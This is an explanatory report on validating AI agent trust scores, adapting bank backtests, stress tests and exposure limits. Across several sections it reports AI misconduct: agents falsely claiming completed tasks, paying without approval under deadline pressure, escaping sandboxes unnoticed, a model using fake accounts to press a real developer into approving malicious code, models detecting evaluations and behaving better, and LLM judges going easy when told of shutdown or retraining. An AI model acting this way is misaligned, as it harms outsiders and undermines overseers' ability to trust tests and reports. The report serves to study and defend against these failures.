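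VantageScore used a version of this approach after the financial crisis. Michel (2010), in *At look at risk models given recent economic volatility*, wrote that half the data for the company's second score came from 2006–2008 and half from 2007–2009. The new score performed 3 per cent better than the old one for new accounts and 2 per cent better for existing ones. Michel, who was writing for Experian, a part-owner of VantageScore, did not say what the percentages measured. Both periods included the crisis, so the data covered few good years. The importance of recently opened credit in the score rose from 10 to 30 per cent, a large change for a model only a few years old.

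In an agent's record, a bad year might correspond to an outage or a week of impossible deadlines. An operator who deletes such periods as unrepresentative, or lets a forgetting factor erase them, loses the most useful data.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These tests all use only accepted cases. Just as lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they reject, an operator that gives large tasks only to agents scoring above 0.99 never learns how the other agents would have handled those tasks.

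A backtest of accepted agents can show that scores above the cut-off were well calibrated, but not whether the cut-off separated good agents from bad ones. Suppose the accepted agents fail on 2 per cent of large tasks, as their scores predicted. If the rejected agents would also have failed on 2 per cent, the operator turned away useful agents for no benefit. The backtest would not reveal this, because the record has no results for the rejected agents.

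A lender can get some of the missing data by accepting a random sample of the people it would normally reject. The invented lender in the earlier table loses an average of $67 on each borrower who scores 580. Lending to 500 of them in a calm year would cost about $34,000 and produce about 60 failures. The same loans would cost about $161,000 in the bad year. The sample has to be random, because a loan officer who picked the most promising applicants would make the group look safer than it is.

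A cheaper option is for operators to have an agent prepare a task without carrying it out. A low-scoring agent could draft a $50,000 payment, and staff could compare it with the correct one before any money moved. This would reveal a misread amount or a wrong account number. It would reveal less about misconduct, because the agent might recognise the trial and behave better than usual.

### What US guidance now covers

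In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced the 2011 US guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes out-of-time tests, backtests, and monitoring for changes in a bank's customers, products and data. It also warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and may call for further analysis, which applies when a score earned on $10 payments sets the limit for a $50,000 one.

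The guidance is not binding, and regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance might still cover a bank's statistical score for its agents, even though it does not cover the agents. The agencies said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models.

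The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess AI in banks. The name follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

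According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may reassess each use of AI after a material change and may monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Both are sensible aims for a backtest of agents, but the framework sets no requirements for banks.

### How to backtest an agent's trust score

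An operator would begin by saving every agent's score on, say, 1 January, along with the formula behind it and the failure rate it implies. It would also write down what counts as an incident and how long it will wait for incidents to surface, then change none of this until the test ends. An operator with dated logs could run the same test on last year's work, provided that each score used only what the operator knew at the time. For example, a complaint that arrived in February about a payment in December must not affect the January score.

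The operator then needs more than the agent's own report to find out what happened. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) checked the results of five agent set-ups on 108 benchmark tasks. All five models falsely claimed to have completed some tasks and passed some tasks without any traceable work behind the answer. An operator could borrow from the bank rules by counting incidents twice, once as they happened and once as if nobody had corrected the agent, and using the higher number. The eight mistakes that the bookkeeper caught in the earlier example would count against the agent. A task with missing logs would count as a failure.

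Next, the operator splits the results by stakes and conditions as well as by date. In this invented example, the scores imply that 0.2 per cent of tasks will fail:

| Tasks | Number | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, normal day | 19,000 | 38 | 28 |
| Small, during an outage | 700 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Large, normal day | 280 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Large, during an outage | 20 | 0.04 | 3 |
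| All | 20,000 | 40 | 40 |

The predicted failure rate matches the observed rate exactly across all tasks, but during outages agents failed on three of 20 large tasks. That is 15 per cent, or 75 times the predicted 0.2 per cent. If the prediction were right and failures were independent, the chance of at least three failures would be about 1 in 110,000. A small group of tasks can therefore show that a score is badly wrong, even though 20 successes would have shown very little. The evidence would be weaker if all three failures came from the same outage, because they might share one cause. The operator should also check whether low-scoring agents failed more often than high-scoring ones within each row.

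Real incidents are scarce, so the operator should reuse those it has. For each past incident or near miss, it can compare the agent's score just before things went wrong with the scores of agents that faced the same conditions without trouble. If the two groups had similar scores, the score gave no warning. The operator can also rebuild the situation from saved records and run the current agent through it. This takes more than one run because results can vary between runs. Across the five set-ups that Sediqin and colleagues tested, between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks did not stay within one score band over five runs. Replays cover only failures that have happened or nearly happened.

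Finally, the operator should start a new record whenever it changes the agent's model, prompt or tools, because the old results come from a partly different agent. Starting over makes the test much slower. An agent that handles 300 invoices a month and is updated monthly would never reach the 1,250 invoices needed to match even the bank test. The operator could pool results from all agents running the same version, though those agents would share that version's weaknesses.

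It might also measure how much each update changes the agent's behaviour and restart the record only after a large change. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) proposes a way to measure this for edits to an agent's skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work. So far the method covers one trait, a tendency to seek out data, and has been validated on 63 public skills. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might write an edit to evade it.

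### Has anyone published such a test?

It is unclear whether anyone has published a full backtest of an agent trust score against later incidents. Sediqin and colleagues come close in one respect by asking whether a benchmark score is credible, but they do not test whether it predicts the agent's later behaviour in real work.

Public data are poorly suited to backtesting. Feedback in the ERC-8004 registries has dates, so a researcher could take the ratings as of one date and compare them with what happened afterwards. But missing task links and suspected fake feedback would make the results hard to trust. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they lack the agents' earlier scores. They also lack the number of similar tasks that went well, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

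The companies that run agents are more likely to have the data a backtest needs, because their logs can show every task, its size, and which tools were failing at the time. A payment company with thousands of agents could freeze its scores today and have a first result for small payments within weeks, but it couldn't test them on large payments during an outage until one happened.

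## What can stress testing catch, and what does it miss?

A stress test can expose a weakness before it causes losses, which a backtest cannot do. But the tester has to think of the right conditions and predict or simulate them accurately. An AI agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

### How a bank stress test works

The tester first chooses a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 10 per cent and house prices fall by a quarter. A loss model then estimates how many borrowers would default in those conditions and how much the bank would lose on each. The tester takes these losses from the bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else has to:

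remaining capital = starting capital + income − (loans × default rate × share lost per default)

If too little remains, the bank faces a consequence, such as having to raise more capital or stop paying dividends.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans and $70 million of capital, and its supervisor wants at least $50 million left at the end of a recession scenario. The loss model predicts that 5 per cent of the loans will default and that the bank will lose 40 per cent of each, or $20 million. With $15 million of income, the bank ends with $65 million and passes. If the recession then happens as described but defaults are four times as high as predicted, the bank loses $80 million and comes close to collapse, with only $5 million left.

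### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

From 2002 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight used a stress test to decide how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, needed. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) recall in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that prominent economists put the companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if they met this standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the rescue eventually cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

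OFHEO based its scenario on a real regional slump. The law required it to find the worst mortgage losses that any sizeable group of neighbouring states had suffered, and it chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test assumed that house prices across the country would move as they had in that part of the South between 1984 and 1993. The companies had to stay solvent through ten years of these conditions, with interest rates rising sharply in one version and falling sharply in another.

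Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted the loss model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Towards the end of 2007, about 2 per cent of the companies' loans were defaulting within two years, and in 2008 about 2.5 per cent. The model predicted around 0.5 per cent, even when the researchers gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually followed.

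As in Kiefer and Mayock's study, the default risk associated with a small down payment had changed the most. Borrowers who put down less than 10 per cent were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40 per cent in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008.

The researchers then asked what the test would have found if OFHEO had kept its model up to date. The companies had to hold at least 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed. The table shows when the estimated losses in OFHEO's own scenario would have exceeded that amount:

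| Loss model | Losses exceed 45 cents per $100 | Estimated losses per $100 in the third quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | $0.51 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $1.70 |
| Refitted, with more information | Second quarter of 2007 | $3.70 |

With the original model, the warning came in the same quarter as the rescue. Refitting the model would have brought the warning forward by nine months without any new kind of data. The third model added credit scores, loan paperwork, and county-level unemployment and house prices. Unemployment and house prices accounted for most of the difference in the forecasts, while credit scores and paperwork hardly changed them. A score can rank borrowers well and still add little to an estimate of total losses in a slump.

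The law required OFHEO to publish the whole test, down to the individual weights. This let outsiders check the test, but it also meant that any real change would have required a slow official process, which is one reason OFHEO left the model alone.

The scenario was too mild as well. House prices fell by 11 per cent from peak to trough in the test and by almost 18 per cent in reality. Frame and colleagues do not fault OFHEO for this, because a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth, and because hardly anyone else had expected such a large fall. They are more critical of the scenario's timing, because it had prices rising by 2 per cent over the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are most likely to default. With the actual path of prices and the best of the three models, the test would have shown too little capital by the third quarter of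 2006, two years before the rescue.

Even this improved test would have detected no problem for most of the preceding years. The researchers attribute this to a rule limiting the test to loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. A government review had advised against projecting future loans because the projections would be speculative and add complexity to an already complex model.

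Trust scores make this gap more serious because a good score changes what an agent does next. An operator can at least partly close the gap by testing the agent on the work it would do at the next level of authority, as well as its current workload.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing scenario

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of a risk that the Federal Reserve's main scenario had left out. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In the severe scenario for 2022, a deep recession kept short-term rates near zero and pushed the ten-year rate down to 0.75 per cent. In reality, inflation led the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate from near zero to more than 4.5 per cent in under a year. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds that accounting rules let it carry at original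 cost, against about $16 billion of equity. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The scenario was only part of the problem, according to the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, published in April 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that the transition rules did not require it to take its first supervisory stress test until 2024. The 2022 test would probably not have helped, because the falling rates in its scenario would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

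A stress test offers no protection if the people who fail it can change the test instead of the business. According to the review, the bank fell short in its internal tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and managers responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions. When another measure showed too much exposure to interest rates, the bank assumed that depositors would keep their money there for longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds it held.

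### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test reduces the reliance on choosing the right scenario. The tester begins with an outcome that would ruin the institution and works back to the conditions that would cause it. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of bonds that lose about 6 per cent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise, and has $12 million of capital. Then:

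rise that wipes out the bank = 12 ÷ (100 × 0.06) = 2 percentage points

The bank found this weakness without having to predict inflation. It now needs to work out whether rates could rise by two points before it had time to sell the bonds. Ten-year Treasury rates rose by about that much in 1994 alone.

The same approach would suit a firm that runs many agents. Suppose a loss of $1 million in a day would bankrupt the firm, and each of its 500 agents can pay out at most $5,000 a day. At least 200 agents would have to fail on the same day to bankrupt it. If each has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, the firm would average one failure a day and would effectively never see 200. It should therefore look for something that could make 200 agents fail together, such as a faulty model update or a corrupted list of suppliers' bank details.

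Reverse stress testing is only a partial answer, because the calculation still depends on a loss model. If OFHEO had asked how far house prices would have to fall to ruin Fannie Mae, its outdated model would have given a reassuringly large figure. A reverse test also finds routes to failure without showing how likely they are, and testers can miss routes they have never imagined.

### A stress test for an invoice agent

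To test how stakes affect the invoice agent from the earlier examples, an operator could write 200 pairs of invoices. Each pair has one invoice for $500 and one for $50,000, with the same supplier, layout and correct decision. Suppose the agent gets both invoices right in 180 pairs, both wrong in five, only the large one wrong in 12, and only the small one wrong in three.

The failure rate is then 4 per cent for small invoices and 8.5 per cent for large ones. Only the 15 pairs with different results help show whether the amount matters. If it made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on the small or the large invoice, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be about 3.5 per cent. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because a difficult supplier or a confusing layout affects both invoices alike.

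The operator would next add pressure step by step, as PropensityBench does. Suppose the approval system is down, and the operator runs the test 200 times with a simulated payment:

| Situation | Runs still going | Agent pays without approval | Agent stops or asks for help | Agent keeps waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 200 | 2 | 18 | 180 |
| Due tomorrow | 180 | 2 | 28 | 150 |
| Due within the hour | 150 | 15 | 15 | 120 |
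| Executive says to pay now | 120 | 48 | 12 | 60 |

Overall, the agent breaks the rule in 67 runs, or about a third. The rate at each step is more useful because it shows when the agent's conduct changes. The rate is about 1 per cent for the first two steps, then rises to 10 per cent and 40 per cent as the deadline comes within an hour. The operator could therefore arrange for a person to take over before then.

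Part of that rise might come from selection. The most cautious runs drop out of the count early, when the agent asks for help, so the remaining runs may have been riskier from the start. The operator can check this by starting some runs directly at the last step. PropensityBench had no comparison with neutral messages, so the operator should also run one.

Stress-test results need a separate column for stopping and asking for help, because these are neither failures nor completed tasks. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they could do. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without alerting the monitor in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for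 earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all its runs. The 45 per cent figure is a better guide to what the model can do, and the 16 per cent figure to what it did when asked.

Tools should fail in several ways during the test, for example by going silent, returning old data or reporting that a payment failed when it went through. These failures need to happen inside the simulation, unlike the higher fees that TruthMarketTwin only announced. The simulation also needs to be well sealed. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage, but a security alert went off. If the test had worked properly, AISI might never have seen how far the model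 would go when honest methods failed.

Hostile inputs need a different measure of success because an attacker can keep trying. If a forged change of bank details fools the agent 2 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The operator should record whether an attack ever succeeds and how many attempts it takes. If no attack succeeds, that result applies only to the attacks the testers tried.

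Finally, the operator would run many copies of the agent through one shared shock and record how many fail at the same time. Testing a hundred copies in each of ten different outages would be more informative than testing a thousand copies in one. The operator should count requests for help in this test too. If 1,000 agents ask within a few minutes and the staff can answer 60 an hour, the last agent waits almost 17 hours. An agent that behaved perfectly when tested alone might act before it gets an answer.

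### Official calls for AI stress tests

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England to start AI-specific stress tests, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The tests would aim to prepare firms for shared market shocks set off by automated systems. The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

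Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) explains that neither body was running AI-specific tests of cyberattacks or market shocks at the time. Britain had also created a regime in 2024 for overseeing outside companies that the financial system depends on, but had yet to bring a major cloud or AI provider under it. This matters for stress tests because firms may not know that their agents rely on the same provider. Only someone with a view of the whole market can test what happens when fifty banks' agents fail together, though each bank can test for failures of its own.

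The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied to the committee in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee's proposal is about the stability of firms and markets. It would not test whether any particular agent deserved its trust score, but the results could show how much damage a wrong score might do.

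### What if the agent recognises the test?

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI agent might recognise that it is in a stress test. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without behaving better as a result. The 96 per cent would also mean less if the model wondered about tests just as often during real work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for an effect on behaviour using tools that read a model's internal activity. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, both Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation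 awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these results and objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

Recognition does more harm to the value of a pass than to the value of a failure. Suppose 10 per cent of agents are unsafe, and an unsafe agent breaks the rules in 80 per cent of stress tests that it takes for real work. A safe agent breaks them by accident in 1 per cent. Now suppose that unsafe agents recognise 90 per cent of tests and behave perfectly when they do. Bayes' rule gives these results:

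| | Chance that an agent is unsafe after a pass | Chance that it is unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents never recognise the test | 2.2% | 90% |
| Unsafe agents recognise 90% of tests | 9.4% | 47% |

In the second case, a pass hardly changes the original 10 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe. A failure still raises that chance nearly fivefold, which is reason enough to investigate before giving the agent any more authority.

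Failures may mislead too, because a model that thinks everyone in the test is imaginary may do things it would never do to a real person. AISI faced this possibility after testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left its internet access on, and safeguards against misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

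*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes re-creating the incident in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker results. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, since the victims of the original incident were real and the model's belief did not protect them. An agent that ignores the rules whenever it suspects it is in a simulation is dangerous if it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

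Newer models behaved better in such tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for a trust score, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Making a pass worth more

One reply to the objection is that an operator can make the tests more realistic by building them from saved records of real work, with the original documents, typing errors and slow tools. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a task is a test.

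Disguising a stress test is harder than disguising an ordinary test, because rare conditions look suspicious. If an agent has paid only $500 invoices for a year, a $400,000 invoice with a midnight deadline and a broken approval system may look like a test, however well the operator forges the paperwork. Records of real outages and near misses are probably the best source of material because they contain the oddities of real emergencies, but a firm that has never had a serious outage will have few of them.

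The other reply is to accept some suspicion and measure its effect. An operator could add an obvious clue, such as a supplier called Test Company Ltd, to a random half of the runs. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 1 per cent of runs with the clue and 5 per cent without it. The agent evidently behaves better when it suspects a test. If it was somewhat suspicious in the other runs too, its failure rate in real work could be higher than 5 per cent. If both rates were 5 per cent, the operator would have more reason to trust the result. Random assignment matters because the runs that naturally arouse suspicion may also be the strangest or most difficult.

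The operator could also discard every run in which the agent seemed to suspect a test. But if that happened in 96 per cent of runs, only 40 out of 1,000 would remain. If the agent broke no rules in those 40, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if all 1,000 runs were usable and free of violations. Getting 100 usable runs would take about 2,500 attempts.

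This method also relies on the agent's written reasoning to reveal its suspicions, and that reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. An agent may suspect a test without mentioning it, so tools that read its internal activity could become more important.

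Developers can also try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Under Anthropic's published principles, which cheema quotes, Claude may say that it might be in a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. If this training worked, it wouldn't matter if a model recognised a test. An operator would still need the experiment with random clues to find out whether the training had worked.

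### When the grader goes easy

Large stress tests produce more transcripts than people can read, so testers often use a language model as the judge. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they are told what their scores will lead to. Three models judged the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a short note saying that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

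The judges tended to become more lenient, especially with subtly harmful responses. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1 per cent of these unsafe under neutral instructions and 26.0 per cent when it was told that low scores meant retraining. The figure fell furthest, to 23.3 per cent, when it was told that high scores meant release to the public. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because a careful judge should be stricter before a wide release.

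The average effect was much smaller. The paper reports 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the note, but its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average about 1.2 to 2.2 points. On the second benchmark, one judge became slightly stricter on average when low scores meant shutdown. Some of the leniency was an improvement, since the judges raised fewer false alarms about harmless responses. All three judges were open models, so the newest commercial ones might behave differently.

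Still, reading the judge's reasoning would not have warned a tester, because a keyword search of 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's judgments found no mention of the consequences of its verdicts. The simplest precaution is to remove any information about what depends on the verdict from the judge's input, including any mention of promotion, retraining or shutdown in the transcripts. A tester of an invoice agent often doesn't need a judge for the main question, because the simulated bank's records show whether the agent sent the money before anyone approved the payment.

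## How can limits contain a score that turns out wrong?

An authority limit, most simply a spending ceiling, caps what an agent may do, whatever its current score. It can contain losses from an error that no backtest or stress test has caught, because it works even if nobody knows the score is wrong. Bank regulators developed such limits for loans, and most have a fairly direct equivalent for AI agents. They also have drawbacks, which may be worst in a crisis.

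### What bank rules add to an estimate

Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a bank that uses its own default estimates to calculate how much capital it needs must add a margin that reflects how wrong those estimates might be. The margin must be larger when the bank has little data, or when its lending standards or rating system have changed.

The simplest way to add a margin for an agent is to use the upper bound on its failure rate instead of the average. After 300 clean tasks, the beta formula gives an average of about 0.33 per cent, but the upper bound is about 1 per cent. If the agent's model or tools were updated, the margin would need to be wider until new results came in.

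Banks must also estimate what share of a loan they lose when a borrower defaults. This share often rises in a recession, when repossessed houses sell for less, so the estimate must allow for a downturn where one would increase the share lost. The estimate can never be lower than the average share lost across all past defaults. Averaging over defaults instead of years gives bad years more weight, because more loans default in them.

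The share of a mistaken payment that a firm loses can also rise under stress. Suppose a firm loses 40 per cent on a normal day, because it can often recall the money, but 90 per cent during a banking outage. If two of its last ten mistakes happened on normal days and eight during outages, its average loss is 80 per cent, but a cautious firm would plan for the 90 per cent it loses in an outage.

These adjustments are difficult to make. The EBA (2026), the European Union's banking authority, included simpler approaches to both the margin and the downturn estimate in a discussion paper on simplifying the rules.

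Other rules apply however good a bank's record looks. The rulebook on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website sets a minimum default risk of 0.05 per cent a year in the capital formula for most loans to companies and banks. The EU (2024) also limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital below what a standard formula requires, because the 2008–2009 crisis showed that such models tended to underestimate risk. An operator could likewise treat every agent as having a failure rate of at least 0.05 per cent, and let a good score raise a standard spending limit by no more than half.

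Capital can cover losses above the average that a lender expects. In the one-factor model described earlier, borrowers with an average default risk of 2 per cent default at a rate of 17.6 per cent in a one-in-1,000 year. If the bank loses 40 per cent of each bad loan, it needs about 6 cents of capital per dollar lent to survive such a year, on top of its average losses. The agents with an invented correlation of 0.5 would fail 57 per cent of the time in a one-in-1,000 period. If each failure lost the whole amount, their operator would need about 55 cents of capital per dollar entrusted to them. Few firms could afford that, so most would have to limit the amount at risk.

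Banks have such a limit because capital formulas assume that a bank's loans are many and small. The Open Risk Manual's *Large Exposures Framework* explains that these formulas are not designed to protect a bank from the sudden default of one large borrower. The default of the investment firm Archegos, for example, caused several banks large losses, according to the BIS. Under the rule, a bank may not have more than 25 per cent of its core capital at risk with any one borrower, according to the FSI's *Large exposures standard* (2022), a summary from the BIS's training institute. Several borrowers count as one if one controls the others, or if financial trouble at one would spread to the rest.

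Agents that run on the same model should probably count as one borrower too. A firm with $400,000 in reserves and 50 such agents would then let the whole group put $100,000 at risk, or $2,000 each if split equally. A shared total would be more flexible, because any agent could make a $5,000 payment as long as the group's unchecked payments stayed below $100,000.

### Working out an authority limit

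An operator can calculate how large a task to allow from the loss it is willing to accept:

largest task = tolerable expected loss per task ÷ (upper bound on failure rate × share lost per failure)

Suppose the agent saves $60 of staff time on each task, so the operator will accept an expected loss of up to $50. The agent has passed 300 tests on tasks of the relevant size without a failure, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its failure rate. If a failure loses the whole amount, the operator can allow tasks worth up to $50 ÷ 0.01, or $5,000.

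| Tests in this band of stakes | Failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Largest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% | $500 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | $5,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | $3,200 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | $1,900 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | $50,000 |

Small tasks should not count towards these totals. If the agent had also completed 9,700 tasks worth less than $100 each, pooling the results would give the operator 10,000 clean tasks, an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate and a limit of about $167,000. But the true failure rate on large tasks could still be close to 1 per cent, because only 300 of the results come from large tasks. The expected loss on a $167,000 task could then be about $1,670, or 33 times what the operator meant to accept. Pooling would also let an owner raise the limit by running thousands of trivial tasks before one large theft.

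The tests should include amounts close to the limit, since 300 clean payments of $1,000 don't show what the agent does at $5,000. By this method, a $50,000 limit requires 3,000 clean tests on payments of about that size. Sharif's draft requires 500 successes of any size for the final promotion.

An operator can set a separate limit for bad conditions. If the agent has passed all 60 tests in simulated outages, the upper bound for outages is 5 per cent and the limit is $1,000. An operator who can't tell quickly that an outage has begun should use the lower limit all the time.

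The calculation is only as reliable as the tests, and it is easy to misuse. If the operator tries ten agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time, or ten versions of one such agent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes all 300 tests by luck. The operator should therefore record every attempt. An agent that recognises the tests may also do better in them than in real work.

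A per-task limit needs a daily limit as well. At 200 tasks a day, a tolerance of $50 per task adds up to $10,000. An agent could also get around a $5,000 per-task limit by splitting a $50,000 payment into ten.

### Harm that an average hides

A 1 per cent chance of losing $5,000 has an expected cost of $50. So does a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $5 million, but that loss could bankrupt a small firm. The operator would also need about 300,000 clean tests to confirm that the chance was so low.

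Rare failures of this kind have happened. Holistic AI (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real production systems. That is about 0.002 per cent of runs. With a $50 tolerance, the formula would justify tasks worth about $900,000 on such a record. But the harm fell on outsiders who had not agreed to any tolerance, and a refund would not undo the unauthorised access.

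An operator therefore needs a second ceiling based on the most harm a single action could do. For payments, this could be the share of reserves described above. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing customers' medical records, do harm that has no obvious monetary value. An agent should not be able to take these actions alone, whatever its score.

Making an action reversible can raise the limit more than running another thousand tests. If the firm holds each payment for a day and recovers 90 per cent of any mistaken one, it loses only 10 per cent, and the limit in the example rises from $5,000 to $50,000. This works only if someone checks the payments during that day. The firm should calculate the limit using the recovery rate it expects in an outage, when the people who recall payments may be overwhelmed.

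### Scores that are narrow and temporary

The simplest way to keep small successes from counting towards large tasks is to give an agent several scores, each starting with no evidence. The invoice agent might have one for paying known suppliers less than $500, another for paying them up to $5,000, and a third for changing bank details. But more categories leave less evidence for each. An operator with ten kinds of task and four sizes would need 12,000 clean tests to reach 300 in every category, so it should separate only tasks that could plausibly fail for different reasons.

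The score also has to be tied to a particular version of the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its spending authority, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. The old record would then not carry over unnoticed when the agent is sold or updated.

Evidence should expire even without an update. Hood's draft standard timestamps the score, but a recent score can still be based on old results. If each test counts for a year and an operator with 300 clean tests lets 200 lapse, the upper bound rises to 3 per cent and the limit falls to about $1,700, without anyone having to decide that the agent has become less trustworthy. Failures in rare conditions should count for longer than routine successes.

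Suspension has to take effect faster than expiry. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The operator should decide in advance what triggers a suspension. A firm whose agents complete 5,000 tasks a day around the clock and fail on 0.2 per cent of them would have ten failures a day. If two failures in one hour suspended every agent, chance alone would cause about three suspensions every two days. With a trigger of five failures in an hour, there would be less than one false alarm a year.

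This assumes that the firm learns of failures within the hour. If it takes a week to discover mistaken payments, the trigger should be something the firm can see at once, such as a payment service going down or the model's supplier announcing a fault.

### Proof and deposits

Hu and Rong (2025) argue in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that reputation alone should never decide whether an agent can take an important action. They compare six grounds for trusting an agent: credentials from others, its own claims, proof, money at stake, reputation, and constraints on what it can do. Proof means evidence that another computer can check, such as a digital signature on an approval or a hardware record of which code ran. They raise the familiar objections to reputation, that agents can fake ratings, discard identities and time their betrayals.

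They propose four tiers, with the tier depending on how much harm the action could do:

| Tier | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
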